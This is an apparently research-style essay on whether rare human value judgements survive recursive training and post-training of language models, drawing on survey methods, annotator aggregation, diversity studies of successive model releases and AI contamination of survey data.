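In the closest experiment, researchers in 2025 measured political slant as they trained GPT-2 repeatedly on its own output, starting from a balanced collection of US media. According to *the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), the model came to favour right-leaning media, so balanced starting data doesn't guarantee that later models stay balanced. But an average slant doesn't show which positions disappeared. When Kovač and colleagues experimented with senators' tweets, extreme content on both sides became rarer, which could leave the average slant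 unchanged.

The drift may not be general. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether particular traits grow stronger over repeated cycles of fine-tuning and concluded that they mostly don't. Studies of other recent chains measured different things. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) tracked perplexity on 200 human-written paragraphs about financial risk, and *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) compared medical content and wording over three rounds.

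Adding a survey to such an experiment would take little extra work, since the evaluator would only have to put the same questions to every generation. The theory of resampling suggests that, in the replacement chain with 100 training answers, the normalised Wasserstein distance from people would average about 0.025 after one generation and nearly 0.06 after five. Both are far larger than the 0.005 that the loss of "never" adds in case A, because random changes in the common answers account for most of the distance. An evaluator could therefore use the distance to detect drift early, but would still have to check the share of "never" to find out whether that answer had survived.

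## Has a rare judgement been lost, or is it only no longer voiced?

A model that has stopped answering "never" to the question about lying may still be able to defend that answer when asked, or to state correctly that a few people hold it. An evaluator has to test these abilities separately, because they can disappear at different times and repair is much easier while some of them remain. Before testing, the evaluator needs to know what kind of judgement "never" is and whether the people who gave that answer meant it.

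### Four kinds of rare judgement

A value judgement can be rare in at least four ways:

- A rare answer to a common question, such as "never". Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives a real example from a Pew poll, in which 3.9 per cent of respondents said that the federal government should not increase spending on education.
- A judgement about a rare situation. A woman with dementia asks her friend every day where her dead husband is. People who have faced this may largely agree on what to tell her, but few have written about it.
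- A rare reason for a common answer. Most people who accept white lies want to avoid causing hurt. A few may accept them because a friend who asks "Do I look all right?" wants encouragement, and both friends know it, so nobody is deceived.
- A rare exception to a rule. Someone may approve of praising a friend's bad cooking, except when the friend is about to put her savings into a restaurant.

Counting survey answers detects only the loss of a rare answer. The dementia case needs its own question, and the usual response to it may prove common once that question is asked. If a model loses a rare reason, the shares of all five survey answers can stay the same, so the evaluator has to sort the reasons given in free-text answers. To test for an exception, the evaluator can use two cases that differ in one condition, such as whether the friend plans to open a restaurant. A model that has lost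 the exception will judge both cases alike.

### Considered or careless?

Careless respondents distort rare answers the most. Suppose 5 per cent of respondents click at random, adding 1 percentage point to each of the five answers. If 2 per cent of all responses are "never", half of those are careless, compared with about one in 45 of the "usually" responses.

Pew Research Center reports that online opt-in polls attract many bogus respondents, who rush through the questions for the reward and cause large errors, particularly in estimates of rare attitudes and behaviours. In one such poll from December 2023, 20 per cent of US respondents under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew was wary of this figure, partly because very few people of any age had given similarly implausible answers to other questions in more rigorous surveys. An evaluator who used an inflated figure as the human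 baseline would conclude that models had lost a view that few people ever held.

Removing suspicious respondents can also do harm. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two data sets with known spammers. The spammers were 19 of the 123 people who rated harmful language in one data set, and 40 of the 207 crowdworkers who answered a survey about their work in the other. The filters often removed people who disagreed with the majority instead of spammers. On the crowdworker survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than click at random. A spammer who repeats the most popular answer agrees with the majority more often than a sincere person with unusual views does. Fleisig and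 colleagues conclude that such filters work best when they remove fewer than 5 per cent of annotators.

Checks against outside records can also remove valid cases. In Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), matching respondents to voter files increased the error for this reason.

A better test is to ask the same people again. In a survey of 1,000 people where 5 per cent click at random, about 10 sincere respondents and 10 random clickers might answer "never". If the sincere respondents repeat their answer and the random clickers click at random again, about 12 people will answer "never" both times, and 10 of them will be sincere. Shuffling the options the second time also exposes anyone who always clicks in the same place.

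Reasons provide further evidence. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled whether one sentence followed from another in 500 cases and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. In a second round, they judged whether the labels and explanations were valid. The same procedure could work for moral judgements if annotators in the second round judge whether the reason supports the answer, not whether they agree with the answer.

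Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied how annotators justified their labels in HateXplain, a data set of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In 58 per cent of the pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, the words both annotators highlighted made up at least half of all the words either highlighted. This suggests that they read the post the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. The evidence isn't conclusive, because even a hasty reader would probably highlight the one slur in a short post. Muhumuza and colleagues also acknowledge that with three annotators, a single dissenter may have misread the post.

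Statistical models can separate the two kinds of disagreement if they are given information about the annotators. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each group of annotators has its own correct label for every item and that each annotator sometimes ignores that label. In a simulation of 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, the method recovered most of the minority's labels, while older methods increasingly returned the majority's. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one correct label for everyone. But like a breakdown of distances by group, it helps only with disagreement that a group shares, and it will treat scattered "never" answers as mistakes.

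### What majority voting removes

Many developers never get as far as this question, because they keep only the majority label. Suppose three people from the survey population label each item. "Never" wins only if at least two of them choose it, which has a probability of

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12 per cent.

With three annotators per item, a judgement that 2 per cent of people hold therefore accounts for 0.12 per cent of the labels, a tail retention of 6 per cent before any training. Adding annotators to each item makes the loss worse, and with five the share falls to 0.008 per cent. A judgement that 20 per cent of people hold keeps about half of its share with three annotators.

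Majority voting also hides how much people disagreed. In HateXplain, annotators disagreed on 49 per cent of the training posts. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one classifier on the majority labels and another with a separate output for each annotator. On posts that split annotators between "hateful" and "offensive", the first classifier's average confidence when it was wrong was 71 per cent, and the second's was 50 per cent. The separate outputs didn't improve accuracy on disputed posts (55 per cent, against 58 per cent for the majority-label classifier), but the researchers averaged them before scoring, which they acknowledge can hide minority predictions.

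Other studies find similar losses in data for post-training. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), most demographic groups considered some content unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. Even widely shared views can disappear. In the corpus examined in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), an objective that allows only one winning response per prompt would discard at least one response with majority support for 79 per cent of prompts.

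If an evaluator then uses the majority labels as the human baseline, none of the metrics in the earlier sections can detect the loss, because the minority judgement is missing from both the baseline and the model's outputs.

### Data sets that keep each person's answer

The alternative is to publish every annotator's response. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares this with courts that issue a binding majority ruling but record the dissenting opinions.

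*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The researchers asked each participant to have two conversations on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Participants rated the replies on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". They also described their values in their own words, which gives some indication of whether an unusual rating reflects a considered view.

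Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has only one rater, and the data can't show how rare a judgement is on a given question. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) partly solves this problem with Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least 10 people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts. Participants explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons, so a rare reason for a common preference may have been recorded.

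Ten people are still few for this purpose. If each of the 2,582 prompts had 10 raters and a view held by 2 per cent of people, that view would appear at least once for only about 470 prompts. The data could show that rare judgements exist but couldn't establish the share of any one of them. To establish that share, an evaluator needs samples as large as those calculated earlier for counting categories, and needs to keep the individual responses.

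### Three levels of retention

An evaluator with a reliable human baseline can test three levels of retention: whether the model produces the judgement by default, whether it produces the judgement on request, and whether it still classifies the judgement as one that people hold.

To measure whether a model voices a judgement by default, an evaluator needs to ask a plain question, use the settings that ordinary users get, and collect enough outputs to count how often the judgement appears. The evaluator should count endorsements and mentions separately. A chatbot that always replies "Usually, though some people think it is never acceptable" mentions "never" in every reply without endorsing it.

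To test whether a model can produce a rare judgement when asked, the evaluator requests a view that few people hold, or gives the model a persona, such as a member of a strict religious community. The prompt mustn't contain the judgement. A prompt such as "Argue that lying is never acceptable" supplies it, and so tests only whether the model can elaborate on it. People who hold the view can then read the output, mixed with statements from real people, and say whether it expresses what they think and their reasons for thinking it.

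Recognition has two parts. One is the probability the model gives to held-out human passages expressing the judgement, which perplexity by stratum measures. The other is the model's estimate of how many people hold it. The evaluator can ask the model to estimate the share of people who hold each judgement on a list of real minority judgements and invented ones that nobody in the human sample gave. A model that gives the real and invented judgements the same share doesn't recognise the real ones. The estimates should allow decimals, since a 0.4 per cent share would otherwise round to zero.

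A model can stop voicing a judgement by default but still produce it on request. Asking for an uncommon view changes the probabilities, so "never" may pass a top-p filter that removes it when the question is asked without that request. In the experiments behind Community Alignment, such requests brought back even broad and common values that models rarely voiced by default.

A model can also fail to produce a rare judgement on request while still recognising it. It might correctly estimate that 2 per cent of people reject all lying but, when asked to answer as one of them, say that lying is "rarely" acceptable. Recognition fails when the model now assigns the human passages about as low a probability as invented ones, and its estimate of how many people hold the judgement no longer distinguishes it from views that nobody holds.

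These levels don't always fail in the same order. Some of the evidence below shows models that produce varied opinions but can't estimate how common those opinions are.

### Playing a respondent and estimating a population

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared these abilities in three base models and their post-trained versions. The tests used 59 four-option Pew questions about economics and covered the general public and six groups, such as Republicans and people with high incomes.

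In the emulation task, a model played a survey participant and answered each question 100 times in its own words. Another language model then matched the answers to the four options. In the estimation task, the model estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table gives the total variation distance from the human answers, averaged over the seven conditions.

| Model | Emulation: base | Emulation: post-trained | Estimation: base | Estimation: post-trained |
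|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-trained models were much worse than base models at emulation in every model pair, and somewhat better at estimation in the two larger pairs. Even at a high sampling temperature of 1.5, their answers had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in word pairs as the base models' answers. For Qwen3 14B and Olmo 3 32B, then, post-training came with less variety in the answers but no loss of knowledge about what people think.

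The base models weren't especially good at emulation either. Their total variation distance was about the same as a uniform guess's, which is 0.271, although they did better than the guess on Wasserstein distance in 20 of 21 comparisons. They also needed a different prompt format, and the judge couldn't match 13 to 21 per cent of their answers to any option. Some of the gap between base and post-trained models may come from these differences.

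Differences between groups were about 70 per cent as large as the real differences in the base models' answers, but about twice as large in the post-trained models' answers. A post-trained model with a religious persona might therefore answer "never" because it exaggerates the group's views, and an evaluator who checked only for that word would mistake the stereotype for a retained judgement. The evaluator would learn more from the model's reasons for the answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues report average distances, not what happened to individual rare answers, so the study doesn't show how often this happens.

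### Behaviour and knowledge in six models

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, made a similar comparison with multiple-choice answers. They define a model's behaviour distribution as the probabilities it gives to the option letters, and its knowledge distribution as the percentages it writes when asked how a group would answer. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, OLMo 3.1 32B, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

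Liu and colleagues used the World Values Survey with the first three models, and the most likely answer differed between the two distributions on 37 per cent of questions. For rare answers, the spread of probability across answers matters more. They measured this spread as entropy on a scale from 0 (all the probability on one answer) to 1 (equal probabilities), averaged over three other sets of opinion questions and all six models.

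| Distribution | Entropy, 0 to 1 | The same entropy on a two-option question |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.32 | about 94% to 6% |
| People | 0.75 | about 79% to 21% |
| Knowledge | 0.85 | about 72% to 28% |

The models' behaviour was far narrower than human opinion, while their stated estimates were slightly too even. An estimate that is too even gives rare answers too much weight, which can look like good retention. A model that knew nothing about the survey on lying and guessed 20 per cent for every answer would give "never" ten times its real share. In an example from Liu and colleagues, OLMo's estimates, made without reference to any country, matched Mongolian opinion better than that of almost any other country among 66. The model had seen virtually no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly. The recognition test therefore needs the invented judgements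 as well as the real ones.

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions that keeps the model's most likely answer and most of the shape of its knowledge distribution. Averaged over the six models, the mixture's top answer matched the model's behaviour 95.6 per cent of the time, up from 71.6 per cent for the knowledge distribution alone. The total variation distance from people's answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture may be useful for simulating surveys, but I think it is the wrong score for monitoring retention, where showing the two figures side by side is more useful. If a model estimates the share of people answering "never" at 2 per cent but doesn't give that answer itself, an equal mixture gives 1 per cent, which makes the answer look partly retained when the model no longer voices it.

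### Can training bring the voice back?

If a model still recognises the range of human opinion, a developer could train it to express that range. Jo fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small chat model, to match the probability of each option letter to the share of people who chose that option in OpinionQA. On questions left out of training, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's and people's answer distributions fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing the best single temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17, partly because changing the temperature can't change which answers the model ranks as more likely.

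Jo also trained separate models on each of eight topics, including religion, politics and technology, and tested them on the others. Nearly every combination of topics showed an improvement. Training on questions about politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions, so the benefit seems to depend on how closely the topics are related. A rare judgement about an unusual situation may not closely resemble any of the training questions. Jo reports only average distances, which can fall a long way even if a 2 per cent answer is still missing.

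The multiple-choice format is a more serious limitation. Jo also asked the original and fine-tuned models eight open questions, including their thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 replies to each question from each model. Jo saw no discernible difference between the two models' replies. The fine-tuned model had learned to spread its probability over answer letters, but this apparently didn't make it voice more varied opinions in prose. With only eight questions and an informal reading of the replies, Jo could have missed small changes. Still, an evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions could have reported a recovery that wasn't noticeable in the model's prose.

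In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on short free-text answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions such as "Besides books, name something people read". On new questions, the share for which the model produced none of the human answers fell from about 30 to 20 per cent. However, the model then broke off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines. Training on short answers can therefore widen the range of a model's short answers but damage its longer writing. The reasons and exceptions behind moral judgements take several sentences, so the training examples for them should probably be full passages.

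### Why silence carries over to the next generation

Suppose the current model in a recursive training chain writes a fraction s of the next model's training text on the question about lying, and people write the rest. The share of "never" in the new training data is then

(1 − s) × 2 per cent + s × the share that the model voices.

If the model never gives the answer, the answer's share of the text is 1 per cent when the model writes half of the text and 0.2 per cent when it writes nine tenths. The model's estimate that 2 per cent of people hold this view doesn't enter the formula. A new model that starts from the old one's weights may inherit some of that information, but one trained from scratch can't.

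The next model may still learn about the judgement from statements that describe it. If the current model often writes that "a few people reject all lying", the next one can learn that such people exist, but that sentence won't teach it their reasons or the cases in which they would make an exception. The ability to recognise the judgement can therefore pass from one generation to the next even when the ability to produce it is lost.

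Preference data can similarly exclude a judgement, because people can only choose among the replies that models offer them. Zhang and colleagues gave everyday requests to 21 models and sampled the replies in sets of four. Only 15 per cent of the sets contained a reply that reflected traditional values, and 30 per cent contained one that emphasised economic or physical security. When they asked a model for four replies that represented diverse values, the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

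They then tested whether a developer could train models towards each of these values, using GPT-4o to stand in for people who preferred them. Models fine-tuned on replies sampled in the usual way beat the originals at about the rate expected by chance. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied replies won around 70 to 90 per cent of the time. This experiment covers one round of post-training rather than a recursive chain, and the values are broad and widely shared. A judgement that 2 per cent of people hold is presumably even less likely to appear among four replies.

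The experiment also shows that while a model can still produce the missing views on request, a developer can ask for them and add them to the training data. Post-trained models tend to exaggerate when they play a group, so someone should compare the generated text with passages from people who hold the view. Once the model can no longer produce the view, those human passages are the only source left.

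## Are successive released models becoming narrower?

In a laboratory chain, researchers decide how much of each model's training text comes from the model before it. Developers of commercial models seldom publish that share, so outsiders can't tell how much of any narrowing comes from recursive training. They can still ask an older and a newer release the same questions and compare how varied their answers are. Recent comparisons seem to disagree. Newer models make a wider range of claims when they write about a topic, but in several product lines their one-word answers have become more conventional.

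### What changes between releases

A new release can differ from the last in training data, size, post-training and default settings at once, which makes the two hard to compare. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories the same short questions and ran into most of the resulting problems. For example, product lines often mix large and small models, so comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.6 Flash means comparing different sizes as well as different generations.

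Default settings are hard to hold constant across models. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should make answers nearly identical from run to run, 47 of the 105 models varied their answers as much as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5. Many newer models also reason before they answer. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers at their default setting than with reasoning off, so a newer release can look narrower only because its developer turned reasoning on.

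Old models also become unavailable. Parikh started with 44 models in July 2026, and three of them were no longer available when the census grew to 105 that autumn. Unless the developer has released the weights, nobody outside the company can ask a withdrawn model new questions.

Post-training alone can greatly change the results. According to Parikh, DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, and DeepSeek trained V3-0324 partly on the output of its own reasoning model, R1, which is a deliberate step of recursive training within a product line. V3-0324 gave the same answer eight times out of eight in 35 of 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7, although it too has model-written reasoning in its ancestry. Training on model output therefore doesn't by itself determine how narrow a release will be.

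### More claims about each topic

In a study first published in October 2025 and later revised, Wright and colleagues compared 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, released between late 2022 and 2025. They tested the models on 155 topics, of which 30 were general, such as feminism and nuclear weapons, and 125 concerned people and events from 12 countries. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests per topic, such as "write me an essay about" the topic, once from memory and once with relevant web passages in the prompt, for a total of about 1.7 million responses.

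Another language model then split the responses, three sentences at a time, into 70 million single claims, or about 40 per response. Software compared each claim with the six most similar earlier claims. If the new claim and an earlier one implied each other, the new claim joined the matching claim's cluster. Otherwise, it started a new cluster. Embedding similarity alone wouldn't have been enough, because "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation had a similarity of 0.94. Wright and colleagues then compared the models at equal coverage using the Hill number of order 1, or effective number of claims.

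By this measure, diversity rose over the three years in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 scored highest, with 2,621 effective claims per topic, more than five times as many as GPT-4o. But every model scored below a web search. The top 40 Google results for each topic contained 3,110 effective claims, 19 per cent more than GPT-5's responses, and the true gap is probably larger because the search sample was less complete.

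Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. In Wright and colleagues' regression, models with up to 8 billion parameters produced about 220 more effective claims per topic than medium-sized models, and those with 27 billion or more produced about 190 fewer. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same text. If a developer makes each release bigger, this effect works against the general rise in diversity.

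Adding web passages to the prompt raised the average from about 940 effective claims to about 1,600. The benefit was greatest for countries whose topics had the most varied search results, and the researchers ran the searches from the United States. They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local languages of eight countries. The models reflected the English version significantly more for five of the countries and the local version significantly more for none. A judgement recorded mostly in another language may therefore be missing even from a model with a high overall score.

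The rise in diversity is weak evidence about rare value judgements in general, because most of the gain could come from additional facts or more elaborate versions of common views. In the survey about lying, suppose an older model gives the five answers in the same proportions as humans, so its Hill number of order 1 is 3.62. A newer model replaces "never" with "rarely" but divides its "usually" answers equally among three different reasons. The clustering method would count these as three claims, because none implies another. The Hill number would rise to 5.64 even though the newer model no longer gives the answer "never".

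The design also favoured well-documented content. Wright and colleagues chose only country topics with reasonably developed English Wikipedia articles, and their top-p setting of 0.9 may have removed unlikely content. An evaluator could still use their clustered claims for a more direct test, by picking out those that express moral judgements and checking which ones an older model made and its successor didn't. But with 200 responses per topic and setting, a claim's absence would often be inconclusive.

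### More conventional first choices

Parikh's census gives every model 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. The main score is surprisal. Each answer scores −log₂ of the share of other models' answers that match it, with a small correction to keep the score finite when none match, and these scores are averaged for each model. An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match it, and 6.6 bits if 1 per cent do. A low average means that a model mostly answers as other models do.

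Most of the models give similar answers. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees they named, and when Parikh asked them to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

Several product lines have become more conventional. GPT's surprisal fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini's fell from 2.11 for 2.5 Pro to 1.20 for 3.8 Flash. Grok and Qwen also declined. Claude dropped from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest score of all, but rose unevenly to 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5. Across six major providers, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large models only with large ones, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. The census therefore doesn't establish a general trend, despite the declines in some product lines.

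Surprisal measures how much a model's answers differ from other models' answers, not how much they vary among themselves. Claude Fable 5 scored well above Claude Sonnet 5 partly because it answered "gouda" when asked for a cheese, but it gave that answer all eight times. Eight answers are also far too few to detect rare content.

### Fewer names by default, nearly as many on request

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured category coverage using Wikipedia's lists of people in six professions. They gave ten models 36 prompts, such as a request for a short poem about a well-known chemist, and collected 100 responses to each prompt from each model. Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its short articles on a physicist. Together, the ten models named only 24 per cent of the 316 women philosophers on Wikipedia's list and 2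 per cent of the 4,983 composers.

Those percentages are less bad than they sound, because the prompts asked for well-known people and the lists include obscure ones. A crowd asked to name a composer would also leave most of the 4,983 composers unmentioned, but the study has no human sample to show how many.

Comparing default answers with answers on request is more informative. Kirsten and colleagues collected default answers by repeating the same prompt. To measure what they call latent diversity, they started a new conversation each time and told the model to avoid everyone it had already named. They didn't design the study to compare releases, but five pairs of older and newer models allow a rough comparison. The table shows how many different valid names each model gave across the 36 prompts, with ten responses per prompt.

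| Older and newer model | Default: older | Default: newer | Names excluded: older | Names excluded: newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | 38 | 41 | 129 | 133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 34 | 150 | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout | 62 | 30 | 144 | 134 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B | 85 | 57 | 106 | 102 |
| Mistral 7B, Ministral 3 8B | 61 | 68 | 129 | 141 |

In three of the five pairs, the newer model gave between a third and a half fewer names by default, but only 4 to 11 per cent fewer when it had to avoid names already given. Over 100 rounds of exclusions, Gemini 3 averaged 88 names per prompt, compared with 64 for Gemini 2.5. The newer models could still produce most of the names they no longer gave by default. The models in each pair differ in size as well as age, so these figures can't isolate the effect of a new release.

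Excluding earlier answers works for names because the evaluator can list the ones to avoid. A looser request may only replace one common answer with another. When Parikh asked the original 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 kinds instead of 4, but 44 per cent of the answers were durian. Similarly, an evaluator who asks for an uncommon moral view could get the best-known uncommon view every time.

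### Why the results seem to conflict

GPT-4o and GPT-5 appear in all three studies, although Kirsten and colleagues used the later version GPT-5.2. Wright and colleagues found that the diversity of claims rose more than fivefold. Parikh found a small move towards other models' answers, from 1.63 to 1.47 bits, within the margin of error. The number of names given by default barely changed.

These results are compatible because the tasks allow different numbers of ideas per response. In a response of up to 2,100 tokens, a model can make the standard points and then add dozens of less common ones. A one-word answer shows only the model's first choice, and a short poem about a chemist usually has a single subject. GPT-5 could therefore add many more points than GPT-4o and still choose the same trees and chemists.

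For moral questions, this difference could affect rare reasons and rare answers differently. A model can pick only one of the five answers as its first choice, so it would pick "never" less often if its first choices became more conventional. A rare reason or exception can appear late in a long response, so it might become more common as responses become more detailed. None of these studies tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to measure short answers and full explanations separately.

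The metric can change the conclusion even when the responses stay the same. Wright and colleagues rescored their responses using the average similarity between embeddings. Most of the improvement over time disappeared, except for the first Gemma models and GPT-5. The differences by model size and between answers with and without web passages also disappeared. Web search still scored as more diverse than the models. The embedding score compared whole responses, so it probably missed new details in essays that were otherwise alike.

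### Which topics disappear?

Every release goes through post-training, which is a likely cause of narrowing in products, separate from recursive training. Parikh scored a version of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of training. Surprisal fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after training on instruction examples, and only to 2.15 after the later stages. Part of the first drop came from the model learning to answer in the required form. In 68 per cent of categories, the base model already ranked the other models' top answer first among the most popular answers.

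In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) identified the content that post-training removes. They compared base and post-trained versions of models from eight open families, so their results concern stages of one release, not successive releases. They gave each model 64 versions of a request to describe the best solution to the climate crisis in one sentence, and repeated each version 50 times. A language model extracted the key terms from the answers, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics. For each topic, they estimated how post-training changed the odds of a mention, allowing for differences between model families and between prompts.

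Post-training made mentions of renewable energy much more common, and mentions of social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear power rarer. Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear in the answers of large post-trained models, but their figure of 44.7 is an odds ratio. If 10 per cent of base answers mentioned renewable energy, an odds ratio of 44.7 would mean that 83 per cent of post-trained answers did, about eight times as many.

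They repeated the comparison on poverty and homelessness, where the average distance between key terms fell by 17 per cent, from 0.71 to 0.59. Individual topics changed far more. The odds of mentioning universal basic income rose 27-fold, and the odds of mentioning landlord reform fell by a factor of 22. If each had started in 10 per cent of answers, basic income would end up in 75 per cent and landlord reform in 0.5 per cent. Landlord reform's tail retention would then be 5 per cent.

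Part of the effect may come from the prompt, which asked for one sentence on the best solution. Post-trained models follow such instructions more closely. In one example, the base version of Gemma 2 9B covered social justice, energy, transport and farming in a single long sentence, while the post-trained version named only renewable energy and carbon capture. The post-trained version might have included the missing topics in a longer answer.

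The direction of change also varied. Mentions of nuclear power became rarer after post-training in the eight open families, but a separate group of leading models, including GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku, mentioned it much more often. The same group mentioned alternative economic systems even less. A new release can therefore make one minority position more common and another rarer.

### Variety within one model and across many

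A country's range of opinions could survive across models in two ways. Suppose that 100 models answer the survey about lying and each reproduces the human shares. Every model then has a Hill number of 3.62, and so do their pooled answers. Suppose instead that each model always gives the same answer, with 2 models saying "never", 8 "rarely", 30 "sometimes", 45 "usually" and 15 "always". The pooled answers still match the human shares, but each model has a Hill number of 1. A person who uses only one model will never see a second view, and if developers withdraw the two models that answer "never", that answer disappears.

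Released models show some variety of this kind. In the study by Kirsten and colleagues, GPT models tended to use one method to prove a theorem of Fermat's, and Gemini models tended to use another. But different models also tend to have the same second choice. When Parikh asked models to name a condiment, 91 per cent of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard". Parikh also counted one vote per model in each of 14 categories and compared the results with the first answers of US undergraduates from around 2004. The models' votes were as diverse as 2.2 equally common answers, and the students' answers were as diverse as 8.9.

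Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models together resist collapse better than one. They made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model (OPT-125M or GPT-2) and divided the same Wikipedia text equally among them. After training, each copy wrote continuations of its share of the original text. The researchers pooled and shuffled all the continuations, divided them equally among the copies for the next round, and continued for ten rounds.

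A single model had the lowest average perplexity on human text over the first two or three rounds, because it had the most human data at the start. Over all ten rounds, groups of four did best. Groups of sixteen started badly but improved, and with a model of 350 million parameters they did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with human text in every round reduced the differences, but larger groups kept their advantage.

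Hodel and West define "diversity" as the number of models, which they derive from the Hill number formula by weighting each model equally. By this measure, any group of sixteen models has a diversity of 16, even if they all write identical text, so the experiment doesn't establish how different the models remained. Each model in a larger group also trained on less text per round, which is an advantage once that text has degraded. Their additional checks suggest this advantage can't fully explain the results. Since they measured success by average perplexity, the improvement could have come entirely from common content.

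The resampling theory suggests that splitting the training data among several models helps rare answers only modestly. If four models split the 100 training answers of the earlier example equally and each writes 25 new ones, the variance of the random change in the pooled share of "never" is 3 per cent smaller than with one model. With sixteen models, it is about 15 per cent smaller. Splitting helps because each model reproduces its own portion, which limits how far the total can drift. Larger gains would require models whose training data differ by more than random sampling, for instance models trained on text from different communities.

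## Which measurements would warn in time?

A warning comes in time if somebody can still repair the loss. Once a chain that trains only on its own output has dropped the answer "never" from the survey about lying, it can't recover that answer by itself. A developer can still restore it from the original human data, from an earlier model that still gives it, or from people who hold that view. The loss becomes permanent in practice when all these sources are gone.

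The original answers are the best source because they preserve both the 2 per cent share and people's own reasons. An earlier model can generate new examples, but only with the reasons it retained, and nobody can use it after the developer deletes its weights. Researchers can survey people again, but they need about 1,000 respondents to find 20 who answer "never", and by then AI may have influenced what those people write.

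*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes recovery from collapse as "nearly impossible", which is true if nobody intervenes in the chain of models. But the review also advises developers to return to a stored model and add human data when their metrics deteriorate, which only makes sense if repair is possible. How late a warning can come therefore depends on how long the last good data or model survives, and developers can extend that time by keeping old data and weights.

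### AI-written answers in human data

AI now writes part of what researchers collect from people. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. The participants came from Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pay people for small online tasks. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use if a participant copied survey text and pasted in a longer passage from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used AI.

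Other estimates are lower. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. That study mainly looked for chatbots completing surveys, whereas Xu and Malkin looked for people pasting in AI answers, so both sets of figures could be right. Prolific's detection tool wrongly flagged none of 124 surveys completed by people, but its false-alarm rate could still be up to 2.4 per cent. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to join the study, objects that outsiders can't check the tool.

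Self-reports fall in between. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that about two thirds of surveyed Prolific users said they had never used a language model for open-ended questions, while a quarter said they did so sometimes and under a tenth very often.

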